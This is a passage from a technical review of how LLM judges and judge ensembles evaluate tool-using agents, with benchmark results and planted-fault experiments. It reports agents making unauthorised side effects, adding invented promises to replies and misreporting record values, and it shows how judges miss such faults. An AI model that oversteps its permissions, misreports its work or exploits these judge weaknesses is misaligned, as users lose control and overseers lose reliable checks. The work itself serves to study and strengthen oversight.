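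In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal, the agent also made an unauthorised change. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked for clarification and any change counted as a violation. On unambiguous tasks the figure was 4.1%, which better indicates how often an agent completes a straightforward task but also causes an unauthorised side effect.

Another kind of evidence is a state difference, which lists what changed in the system between snapshots taken before and after the run. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares this list with the changes the task should have produced. A language-model judge also reads the conversation and tool calls and applies five criteria, including the absence of side effects. A run succeeds only if it meets all five. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.85 out of 1 on the match between actual and expected changes,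 but succeeded on only 48.8% of tasks. A record with one wrong field still earns credit in the match score, but the judge can fail the whole run for it.

The agent's own account is a poor substitute for either. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), two models scored higher when they only had to describe the changes than when they had to make them. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) also scores agents on whether they made the same change twice.

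State differences can miss side effects too. If an agent creates a calendar event and then deletes it, the two snapshots may be identical even though the guests received invitations. A judge of side effects should therefore also see the log of actions and a statement of what the user allowed. On the open web, the judge will often have to rely on records from the agent's side of the exchange, such as its sent mail, because a developer can't inspect the council's inbox.

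### The cost of reading long records

The failed runs that Liang and colleagues collected averaged 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, of which about 49,100 were text returned by the tools. One mistaken decision can be very hard to find in so much material. Every judge that reads the full record also adds to the cost.

For six judges and a record of 50,000 tokens, the sum is:

6 × 50,000 = 300,000 tokens per round

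Ten rounds, as in the code experiment, would take three million tokens if each new record were the same length. The costs in *OSWorld-Pro* imply input prices of about $4 per million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol and $0.20 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. At those prices, one round of reading costs $1.20 with Sol or 6 cents with Luna, and ten rounds cost $12 or 60 cents. These figures exclude the judges' output and the agent's ten runs. Many providers charge less for text repeated at the start of several requests, so placing the record before each judge's instructions could reduce the total.

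One judge with all six criteria would read the record once, so splitting the criteria among six judges adds 250,000 tokens per round. If a programming problem and its solution came to 1,000 tokens, the same split would add only 5,000. An ensemble therefore adds far more tokens for a search agent than it did for the code generator.

Developers could save money by giving each judge only what its role requires. The judge of citation support, for instance, doesn't need the failed queries. But cutting too much may remove the evidence of a fault. If the software passed on only the sentence with the £40 price, no judge could see the expiry date at the bottom of the page.

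### Different routes and inherited mistakes

An agent can usually find a fact in more than one good way. The Larkford agent could have opened the list of charges immediately, or read the old guide, noticed the date and then looked for a newer price. A judge that compares the trajectory with a single reference solution would wrongly penalise one of these routes.

One remedy is to specify milestones instead of a complete route. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes how ToolSandbox, a benchmark for agents that use tools, does this with a graph of intermediate states, some of which must come before others. For Larkford, a milestone might be that the agent finds a price valid this year before it answers. The milestone has to specify the year because the Larkford agent looked up the price twice but found evidence only about an earlier year. *From Evidence to Action* distinguishes between looking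 something up before acting and having evidence about the right object in the right state.

Judges also have to consider each step in light of earlier ones. Tasks in OSWorld-Pro have an average of 9.2 subgoals, and the agent must complete earlier ones before it can attempt later ones. A check of only the final state would give zero to both an agent that failed at the first subgoal and one that failed at the ninth. It would also ignore how the agent reached that state. The OSWorld-Pro judge reads the whole run in one request, which averages about 145,000 tokens including screenshots.

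Even with the full record, it can be difficult to tell whether a subgoal is possible. The strongest OSWorld-Pro judge scored 94.3 out of 100 for recognising when a step completed a subgoal, close to the 97.6 for independent human annotators. For recognising whether the subgoal was feasible, it scored 61.9, compared with 91.6 for the humans. An option can seem to be missing until someone opens the right menu. Judges of a search agent's decision to stop face a similar problem, because a fact that the agent has not found may still be available elsewhere.

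An early mistake can make later steps look reasonable. The Larkford agent's second search seems a sensible way to check a price when viewed alone, but it is a poor check because the agent had already missed the expiry date and put the old price into its query. In the runs that Liang and colleagues studied, agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the decisive error. A judge that scores those steps separately could report many faults with the same cause, or approve most of the steps because each follows from the one before. Identifying the component responsible for the error is a separate problem.

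### A web that changes after the run

Checking an answer against a web page can be less repeatable than running a unit test on a program, because the page may change. Suppose the Larkford agent had correctly answered £55, and the council then raised the price to £60. A judge that checked the live page a month later might reject the correct answer. The page could also be gone by then, or the website could block automated visitors. On one set of questions, Yu and colleagues found that websites blocked an agent in 392 of 4,666 steps.

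Some test questions hardly expose the problem of outdated sources. Xie and colleagues compared searches of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia with searches of a 2025 copy. Average accuracy on answerable questions was almost the same, at 71.1% and 71.4%, probably because most of the answers had not changed. To test whether judges catch outdated sources, a developer needs questions whose answers have changed.

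Because web pages change, Liang and colleagues give every judge the same frozen record and no web access. Developers can do the same by saving the text of each page and the time the agent retrieved it. A frozen record makes comparisons between judges fair, but it contains only what the agent retrieved. The Larkford agent never opened the council's current list of charges, so a judge with only the record could notice that the £40 price had expired, but it would need to search the web itself to confirm that the new price was £55.

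## Theory: when several judges should beat one

Patel and colleagues back their method with a theorem that compares an ensemble of judges with an ideal judge, but the theorem is weaker support than it first appears. Older results about juries and correlated measurements better indicate when extra judges should help.

### AIME's theorem

Take one prompt x and one output y, and imagine an ideal judge, π*, whose assessments are right on average. The theorem treats an assessment e as a number, such as how far the output falls short of the best possible one. For a single real judge π, the evaluation gap is the difference between the two judges' average assessments:

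Δ = E[e from π*] − E[e from π]

With K judges, π₁ to π_K, and weights α₁ to α_K that add up to 1, the ensemble's combined assessment replaces that of π. The theorem then states:

Δ ≤ |e*| × d(π*, α₁π₁ + … + α_Kπ_K)

Here |e*| is the largest size an assessment can have, and d is the total variation distance. The weighted sum is a mixture. It works like a judge that picks one of the K members at random, using the weights as probabilities, and reports only that member's assessment.

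The total variation distance between two judges is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If judges can only flag or approve an output, and one flags it 90% of the time and another 60%, their distance is 0.3. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009), the source Patel and colleagues cite, instead defines the distance as the largest gap between a function's averages under the two distributions, across all functions with values between −1 and 1. This doubles the scale, so it runs from 0 to 2. The bound follows by scaling these functions up to size |e*|. If the largest gap for functions limited to size 1 is d, the averages of an assessment limited to size |e*| can differ by at most |e*| × d.

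The proof splits the gap into two parts by adding and subtracting the mixture's average assessment. The first part is the difference between the ideal judge's assessment and the mixture's average, which the distance limits. The second is the difference between the mixture's average and the ensemble's combined assessment. This part is zero because Patel and colleagues assume that the combined assessment is the weighted average α₁e₁ + … + α_Ke_K.

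### What the theorem leaves out

AIME joins its judges' critiques into one text instead of averaging their assessments. Patel and colleagues describe this as analogous to a linear combination, but the analogy is loose. If the logic judge reports an error and the correctness judge approves the program, averaging would halve the objection, whereas the joined text includes both the objection and the approval in full.

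The theorem also assumes that the judges are independent, but its proof never uses this assumption. The average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages, however closely the judges agree. The bound therefore holds for six copies of one judge just as it does for six unrelated judges. The gap depends only on average assessments, so it also leaves out the benefit of cancelling random errors.

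The theorem also doesn't show that the gap shrinks as judges are added. To support that claim, Patel and colleagues cite results showing that, under certain conditions, a mixture with enough varied components can approximate any distribution. Those results require suitable components and weights, but a developer has only the judges that existing models and prompts can provide, and doesn't know the ideal judge they should approximate. An ensemble's gap is also fixed once the developer has chosen its roles and weights, just as Patel and colleagues say a single judge's gap is.

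Equal weights can even make the gap larger. Suppose an output contains a fault that the ideal judge always flags. One real judge flags it 90% of the time and another 10%. The equal mixture flags it:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%

On the scale from 0 to 1, the better judge is 0.1 away from the ideal, and the mixture is 0.5 away. The best weighting gives all the weight to the better judge. In general, a mixture is at least as close to the ideal as its members are on average, but it may be further away than its best member.

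A mixture of judges can beat all its members when they err in different directions. Suppose an ideal judge mentions a bad citation half the time and a misread page the other half, while one real judge always mentions the citation and another always mentions the page. Each real judge is 0.5 away from the ideal, but an equal mixture of the two matches it exactly. This is the theorem's best argument for giving judges separate roles. However, a useful critic would mention both faults every time, which requires joining the two critiques, because a mixture gives only one judge's critique at a time.

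Joining also changes the result for the 90% and 10% judges. If they miss the fault independently, both miss it 10% × 90% = 9% of the time, so at least one objection reaches the revising model 91% of the time. The theorem doesn't cover this advantage because it applies to a different way of combining judges.

### Majority votes

The classic argument for using several judges comes from the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) assumes that an odd number of voters, to avoid ties, choose between two options. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1.

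For k voters, that probability is the chance that more than half are right:

P = Σ C(k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than k/2

C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i judges from k. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three judges and 90.1% with nine. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, and the majority of nine judges is right 26.7% of the time.

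The judges also need similar ability. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and a developer adds two that are right 60% of the time. Even if all three are independent, their majority vote is right only 79.2% of the time, because the two weaker judges can outvote the better one.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Judges that don't know each other's votes can still make the same mistakes, for example because they see the same evidence or have similar training. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that when jurors share the same evidence, majority accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading as the jury grows, and this probability is usually below 1.

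Suppose the evidence is misleading in 20% of cases. Each judge is right 80% of the time when the evidence is sound and 20% of the time when it is misleading, so its overall accuracy is 68%. Nine fully independent judges with 68% accuracy would reach 87.5% by majority vote. Nine judges that share the same evidence reach only 78.8%, and adding more judges cannot raise this above 80%. When the evidence is misleading, extra judges make a wrong majority more likely.

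Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, showed that very large groups can converge on the right answer under a suitable voting rule even when their votes are correlated, provided the average covariance between voters (how far their votes vary together) becomes small as the group grows. Adding more judges that share the same weaknesses does not meet this condition.

The average correlation doesn't determine the majority's accuracy by itself. Nine judges can be right or wrong in 512 different patterns, and many different sets of probabilities for those patterns fit the same individual accuracies and 36 pairwise correlations. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) gives one way of assigning the probabilities in which positive correlation lowers a competent jury's accuracy, and another in which it has no effect.

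*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) presents a model of AI judges that works well in one setting. Each item has its own probability q that a judge gets it right. Across items, q averages p and varies more as the correlation ρ between votes rises. It follows a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. The votes on an item are independent given q.

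Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge several times on pairs of answers and predicted how accurate the majority vote would be. When they assumed independent votes, the median error was 7.8 percentage points on one dataset and 9.3 on the other. With the beta model, it was 0.8 and 0.4 points. They estimated ρ from the same votes, so the small errors show that the model fits those votes well but don't test whether it can predict the accuracy of new judges. With p = 70% and ρ = 0.391, the model predicts that the majority of nine judges will be right 73.7% of the time, compared with 90.1% under independence.

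### Counting effective votes

The correlation of 0.391 comes from the nine-judge panel in which Kohli found about two effective votes. That count is the number of independent judges whose average would be as noisy as the panel's.

Record each judge's result on an item as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict. Suppose these values have the same variance v for every judge and the same correlation φ for every pair. The average of k judges then has variance:

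[kv + k(k − 1)φv] / k² = v[1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

The first term in the brackets comes from the judges individually and the second from the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. The average of n independent judges would have variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

For Kohli's panel, this is:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

As the number of judges k grows, the effective number of votes n approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. A hundred judges with the same correlation would provide only 2.52 effective votes. Lowering the correlation helps more than adding judges. Nine judges at φ = 0.20 would provide 3.5 effective votes.

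The correlations in a real panel differ from pair to pair, and Kohli used their average. As a check, he divided the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which measures how strongly the whole panel's errors move together. This method doesn't assume equal correlations, and it gave 2.16.

A panel with few effective votes can still beat its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, used 21 judge configurations with an average error correlation of 0.36. This amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. In Kohli's tests, however, the panel did no better than its best member, or barely better. The formula doesn't include the judges' accuracy, so it can't distinguish these cases.

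The count also depends on what the judges are meant to get right. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label sentences that large groups of people had also labeled, on three tasks. The panel was worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes when measured by right and wrong answers, 2.3 to 3.8 people when measured by how closely its labels matched the spread of human opinion, and 4.2 to 6.5 when measured by the diversity of its errors. More diverse errors do not necessarily cancel each other out. In a four-judge example that Li and colleagues constructed, diversity rose by 14%, but the squared error of the panel's average rose by 25%.

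### When any judge can complain

The joined critiques of an ensemble contain an objection whenever at least one judge objects. If six judges each have 40% recall and miss faults independently, the chance that at least one notices a given fault is:

1 − 0.6⁶ = 95.3%

The same rule multiplies false alarms. If each judge wrongly objects to 5% of correct outputs, the chance that at least one does so is:

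1 − 0.95⁶ = 26.5%

A developer can require more objections before acting. The table shows the results for the same six independent judges.

| Objections required | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 95.3% | 26.5% |
| Two | 76.7% | 3.3% |
| Three | 45.6% | 0.2% |
| Four (a majority) | 17.9% | Below 0.01% |

Each of these judges misses more than half of the faults, so a majority vote catches fewer of them than a single judge does. The vote almost never raises a false alarm.

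The best rule also depends on how common faults are. Suppose 20 of 100 research reports contain a serious fault. One judge would flag 8 of the faulty reports and 4 of the correct ones. Six judges under the "any complaint" rule would flag 19 faulty reports and 21 correct ones, so more than half of the flagged reports would be correct. Requiring two objections would flag about 15 faulty reports and 3 correct ones.

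Repeated rounds make a false objection even more likely. If a correct report went through ten rounds unchanged, and all 60 assessments were independent, the chance of at least one false objection would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

AIME's detection rate follows the "any complaint" rule, since a single listed phrase was enough to count as a detection. At temperature 1, the single judge flagged 31.4% of failing LeetCodeHard programs. At least one of six independent judges with that recall would flag about 90% of them, close to the 91.1% that the six role-specific judges achieved. Extra chances to flag each program could therefore explain a gain of that size, although calls to one model are unlikely to be fully independent.

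Correlation between judges weakens both effects of the rule. Under the beta model with ρ = 0.391, six judges, each with 40% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, would together catch 74% of faults, compared with 95% if they were independent. Their combined false-alarm rate would be 14% instead of 26%. If the judges always agreed, the ensemble would have the same recall and false-alarm rate as one judge.

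*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared rules of this kind using 14 models that judged whether comments on students' faulty Python programs were valid. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of valid comments but caught less than 25% of invalid ones. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. A rule that rejected a comment whenever at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

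That result supports giving a minority of judges a veto, but it also suggests that the judges made some of the same mistakes. If judges with those error rates erred independently, four or more would object to a valid comment less than 1% of the time, but Jain and colleagues observed 4.5%. They needed comments labelled by people to find that four was the best threshold, and another task might need a different one.

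### Why tool use strains the assumptions

When several judges assess a search agent, they usually read the same trajectory. In the Larkford example, all of them would see the old trading guide and the blog that repeated its price, and none would see the council's current list of charges. Their votes would all depend on the same evidence, even if each judge used a different model.

No way of combining judges can make up for evidence missing from the trajectory. Suppose the guide had no expiry date at the bottom, so the record looked the same whether the £40 price was current or outdated. An ideal judge would approve the answer if the price was current and flag it if it was outdated, but judges with only the record would flag it equally often in both cases. If an ensemble flags the answer with probability f, its distance from the ideal is f when the price is current and 1 − f when it is outdated.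 These distances add up to 1 however many judges there are.

Even when the record contains the necessary evidence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between two conditions for a good majority vote, independence and competence. Among runs with the same misleading page, judges' errors may look independent, but each judge may be wrong more often than right, in which case adding judges makes the majority less reliable. Judges that are competent across all runs can still fail together on the runs where a check matters most.

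Averaging critiques also makes less sense for an agent with tools. If one judge recommends another search and a second recommends stopping, there is no useful halfway point. Some objections should count for more than others. If the judge that checks side effects finds an unauthorised email in the log, the email is still unacceptable even if five other judges approve the answer.

Giving judges separate roles may still help, because it can direct them to different parts of the record. Suppose half of an agent's faulty runs contain a bad citation and the other half contain a misread page. One judge catches 80% of the runs with bad citations and none of the others, while a second judge catches 80% of the runs with misread pages and none of the others. Each judge then has 40% recall overall. The table compares this pair with two other pairs whose judges also have 40% recall each.

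| Pair of judges, each with 40% recall | At least one objects | Both object |
|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 40% | 40% |
| Independent | 64% | 16% |
| Specialise in different faults | 80% | 0% |

The specialists are the best pair if the developer combines their critiques and the worst if both must object. Their detections have a correlation of −0.67, which works out to six votes under the effective-votes formula. That number is meaningless as a guide to voting here, since requiring both to object would never catch anything. The formula is meant for judges that answer the same question, and the specialists answer different ones.

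The example assumes that each judge is good at its role and that the roles cover the faults that occur. If both judges use the same underlying model, they may share weaknesses, such as a tendency to skip small print. A judge that could open the council's current list of charges would have evidence the others lacked, so its mistakes would be less likely to match theirs.

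## Tests with planted faults

The calculations above take each judge's recall and false-alarm rate as given. To measure them, researchers need runs whose faults they already know. People can label runs by hand, but long records take hours to read and labellers make mistakes. Researchers can instead take a good run, insert one fault, and check whether the judge flags it. Software engineers have used a similar method, called mutation testing, for about half a century. They put a bug into a working program and check whether their tests catch it.

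Suppose the Larkford agent had opened the council's current list of charges and correctly answered £55. A researcher could copy the record, replace that page with the old guide for traders, and change the answer to £40. The original run is the clean parent of the faulty copy. The judge assesses the two separately, without knowing that they are related.

Paired discrimination is the judge's flag rate on the faulty copies minus its flag rate on their clean parents. For n pairs:

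Δ = (b − c) / n

Here b is the number of pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty copy, and c is the number in which it flags only the parent. A perfect judge scores +1, and a judge that flags everything or nothing scores 0. If a judge flags 80 of 100 faulty runs and 70 of their 100 parents, its recall is 80% but its paired discrimination is +0.10.

AIME's detection rates had no such control, because Patel and colleagues counted objections only to failing programs. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) describes the same problem in computer security, where 68 models looked for vulnerabilities in pairs of similar code. Of these, 64 gave the same answer for both halves of a pair more often than chance would explain. Scores that ignored the pairing mostly reflected how readily a model flagged any code.

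### A refund desk with 300 planted faults

In *trajectory-judge*, Hadi Mohammadi simulated the support desk of an online shop. The agent has seven tools for looking up customers, orders and refund policies, checking whether an order is eligible, issuing refunds, passing cases to a person, and replying. A written procedure sets out the steps, requires the refund to match the authorised amount, and limits the reply to what the tool results support.

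A script that always follows the procedure produced 100 clean runs. Another program made each faulty run by changing one thing in the script's list of tool calls and replaying the list, so the simulated shop generated every tool result. The refund tool pays out even if the agent has skipped the eligibility check, much as a real payment system would. An agent can therefore break the procedure and still issue the right refund. The full set has 400 trajectories, made up of the 100 clean runs and 50 faulty runs for each of six fault types.

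Mohammadi tested two main judges, both based on Qwen 2.5 14B, a small open model. The reply-only judge received the request and the final reply. The step-checking judge received the whole trajectory and instructions to check each step against the procedure.

| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step-checking judge: recall | Step-checking judge: Δ |
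|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Issues a refund without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stops before acting | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

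The four zeros follow from the design. Those faults leave the reply exactly as it was, so the reply-only judge receives the same text for the faulty copy as for its parent. Write V for what the judge sees:

If V(faulty) = V(clean), then P(flag | faulty) = P(flag | clean), so the expected Δ is 0.

This holds for any model and any number of judges, as long as the judges see only the request and the reply. It does not apply to a judge that can look up the shop's records, which give it other evidence.

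The reply-only judge still had 34–76% recall on these faults, because it also flagged many correct replies. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs with a full-price refund, but none of the 50 in which the agent rightly refused a refund because the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. Two of the fault types can occur only when a refund is due, so they occurred in runs that the judge tended to flag anyway. When Mohammadi repeated the test two months later on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four types fell to 20–26%. The judge had the same evidence as before, and its paired discrimination was still zero.

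### Flagging everything, and voting

The table gives the overall results for these two judges and two others.

| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply-only, 14B model | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Step-checking, 14B model | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Majority of three step-checking samples, 14B model | 84% | 1% | +0.81 |
| Step-checking, 8B model | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

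For the reply-only judge, recall minus the false-alarm rate is 28 points, but paired discrimination is only 16. The first figure is distorted because the clean runs were spread evenly over six kinds of request, while the faults were concentrated in refund cases, where the judge also flagged more of the clean runs. Paired discrimination avoids this by comparing each fault with its own parent. Mohammadi calculated it from the 251 faults whose parents the judges had also assessed.

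The 8B model, Llama 3.1, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. It would score almost perfectly on a measure like AIME's. Its critiques contained some information, since they named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged. But in a critique ensemble, it would also send the agent an objection to every correct run.

Taking a majority vote of three samples tripled the running time without a measurable gain, because the samples tended to miss the same faults. The majority missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases no sample objected. Counting an objection from any one sample as a detection raised recall for this fault from 16% to 36%, while the false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2%. Combining the samples' critiques would improve recall in the same way, but would still miss any fault that every sample misses.

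### The promises that the step judge missed

Mohammadi planted an invented promise by adding one of four sentences to the reply, leaving the procedure intact. The step-checking judge caught one of these sentences, an apology with a voucher, all eight times it appeared. It caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and approved the run with 92% confidence. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented promise in its explanation and accepted it.

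The judge had the necessary evidence, and its instructions prohibited unsupported statements in the reply. It may have checked the tool calls closely and the reply only superficially, but four sentences and one small model are too little evidence to be sure. The equivalent fault in a search agent would be a careful search followed by a report with a claim that no page supports. This is a reason to use a separate judge for citation support, although Mohammadi did not test a separate check of the reply.

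A further experiment varied the judge's instructions and what it saw separately, and found that instructions to check each step helped only when the judge could see the steps. On the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, a judge that saw every step scored +1.00 when told to check each one and +0.69 when told to assess only the reply. A judge told to check each step but shown only the reply scored about zero. The instructions to assess only the reply made the most difference for the unnecessary second look at an order, which the judge flagged in 6 of 50 runs instead of all 50.

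A critique also has to describe the fault correctly. The step-checking judge gave the wrong type for 74 of the 257 faults it detected. But for the five types in which the fault is a step the agent took, it named the correct step every time it detected a fault.

### What tool results add

A script produced all of Mohammadi's clean runs. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used the same design, but real agents produced 137 of the 193 clean runs and the rest were scripted. The agents looked up patients and placed orders in a simulated hospital record system. The 416 planted faults included orders for the wrong patient, doses ten times too high or too low, and skipped laboratory checks.

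Ghafouri gave six open models increasing amounts of evidence. The table shows their average results when they had instructions to examine each step.

| What the judge saw | Δ when the answer was unchanged | Δ when the answer changed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the tool calls | +0.46 | +0.16 | 39% |
| Also the tool results | +0.81 | +0.68 | 7% |
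| Also the agent's reasoning | +0.81 | +0.59 | 6% |

Showing judges the tool results raised detection and sharply reduced false alarms. The calls alone show that the agent looked up a patient's potassium level, but not what the level was. For a search agent, the tool results are the search results and the text of the pages, which can take up most of the record. Leaving them out would save money, but Ghafouri's results suggest that judges would then miss more faults and raise many more false alarms.

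Seeing the agent's reasoning did not help the judges overall, and it made them worse at noticing when the agent had misreported a value from the patient's record, with paired discrimination on that fault falling by 0.18. A plausible explanation from the agent may have persuaded some judges, so a judge that checks whether the agent read the record faithfully is worth testing without the agent's notes.

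Ghafouri also read 40 explanations from judges that had wrongly approved a run. In nine, the judge identified a contradiction between the reported value and the record but still rated the run safe. A panel that combined only the verdicts would discard this information, whereas a critique ensemble would pass it to the agent.

The best of the six judges scored 0.81 on paired discrimination, and combining all six raised this only to about 0.85 because their errors overlapped. Adding a rule-based checker, which is ordinary software, helped more. A majority vote of the judges caught 87% of the faults and the checker caught 71%, but together they caught 97%. The vote caught all the wrong medical codes and the checker caught none, but the checker caught 70% of the misreported values and the vote caught 35%.

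### An outdated source and an incomplete record

The original Larkford run went wrong by relying on an outdated page. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) planted this kind of error using internet technical standards, because the publisher of those standards records which document replaced which. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that cited the old document.

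The test matched the planted fault with three correct answers. The first cited the new document, the second cited the old document for a date when it was still in force, and the third cited an older document that a newer one had amended but not replaced. A judge that rejected every answer that cited an old document would catch every fault, but it would also reject the last two correct answers.

Each judge received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. From this evidence alone, GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 outdated citations and wrongly flagged 8 of the 48 citations of amended documents. The researchers then deleted half of the entries in a record of replacements and added a line from that record to the evidence. For 24 of the outdated citations, the record listed the old document as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

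| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges still had both documents, but they often deferred to the record. After the warning, three of them again caught most of the faults that the record had led them to miss, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none of the amended documents when it had the incomplete record, and eight after the warning. Shah and colleagues think the judges went back to reading the documents as if there were no record, instead of weighing the documents against it.

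Judges can fail together when they share misleading evidence. For example, if a developer gives every judge of a search agent the same list of approved or current sources, a gap in the list could mislead them all. Telling the judges that the list may be incomplete would probably help, but the warning also needs testing on correct answers.

### Planting faults in open-ended research

No script can define the correct run for an open-ended research question. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, therefore started with runs and reports by existing research agents. They did not assume these were free of errors and checked only that the original lacked a particular fault at a particular place.

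A language model then rewrote that step or passage to introduce the fault and left everything else unchanged. Two annotators confirmed that the edited version contained the fault, that the original did not, and that the edit had caused no other major problem. The resulting benchmark, REFLECT, has 472 pairs: 140 with a fault in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools and 200 in its final report.

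Some edits are tiny. One swaps two citation numbers, so each claim points to the wrong source, and another changes "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound. In one of the reasoning faults, an agent that already has results from one dark-matter experiment searches for them again, instead of looking for results from another experiment as it did in the original.

Fourteen models scored the original and the edited version separately. A judge succeeded on a pair only if it gave the original a higher score. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest success rate on reasoning (45.7%), and GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest on tool use (54.5%) and reports (47.5%). Stronger models have since appeared, so current judges may do better.

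The rankings also depended on the kind of fault. GPT-OSS-120B scored only 27.3% on tool use, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 26.4% on reasoning. Developers who want to give judges separate roles may therefore need to test each candidate model on each role.

### Why 50% is not chance level

In REFLECT, a tie counts as a failure, and ties are likely when a judge gives two nearly identical texts whole-number scores from 1 to 5. If a judge's scores are unrelated to the planted fault and it ties on a share t of the pairs, its expected accuracy is:

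(1 − t) / 2

If a judge ties on half the pairs, chance level is 25%. A judge that gives every run the same score gets 0%, which may explain why Qwen3-32B scored 0% on reasoning.

Other researchers treat ties differently. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) counts a tie as half a success, and *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) leaves ties out when calculating accuracy. If a judge scores the original higher in 40 of 100 pairs, lower in 10, and the same in 50, the first method gives 65% and the second gives 80%.

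| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, as in REFLECT | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Half a success | (40 + 25) / 100 | 65% |
| Left out | 40 / 50 | 80% |

All three results are for the same judge. REFLECT's accuracy figures do not separate ties from pairs in which the judge preferred the faulty version, so a score of 45% could come from a judge that often declares ties but is usually right when it picks a version, or from one that is close to guessing.

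Ties are a problem for a developer who uses scores to choose between versions. In another test, the judge had to score the original higher than every one of four to seven faulty versions, and accuracy dropped further, especially for trajectories. Some drop is inevitable, since a single tie or loss counts as a failure. But a judge that gives two reports the same score may still mention the fault in its critique. REFLECT measures the scores, so it gives only indirect evidence about critique ensembles.

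KC also defines nine ways to damage a run that uses tools. They include changing an argument, swapping one tool for another, inserting a call to an invented tool, and altering a tool's result. Another repeats steps unnecessarily, which makes the damaged run longer and tests whether the judge rewards length. KC reports results only for judging ordinary text, with a single 7B model, so how well judges detect these tool-call faults is still unmeasured.

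### Judging one step or the whole run

In holistic judging, the judge assesses the entire trajectory or report at once, while in fine-grained judging it assesses one step or passage at a time. Wang and colleagues compared the two with four models and found fine-grained judging more accurate in every case. The table shows the results, in percentages, when the judge scored several named qualities.

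| Judge | Reasoning: holistic | Reasoning: fine-grained | Report: holistic | Report: fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 55.7 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 55.4 | 32.5 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 34.0 |

The gains probably overstate what a developer would see in use. For a trajectory, the fine-grained prompt contains the earlier steps and one candidate next step to assess. This puts the edited step directly in front of the judge, which no longer has to find it among dozens of others. In practice, the judge would have to assess every step and would have a new chance of a false alarm each time. If it wrongly flagged 2% of good steps, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a correct run of 50 steps would be:

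1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

Reading the earlier steps again each time is also expensive. For 50 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the total is:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens

A holistic judge would read the same record once, for 50,000 tokens. Discounts for repeated text would narrow the gap.

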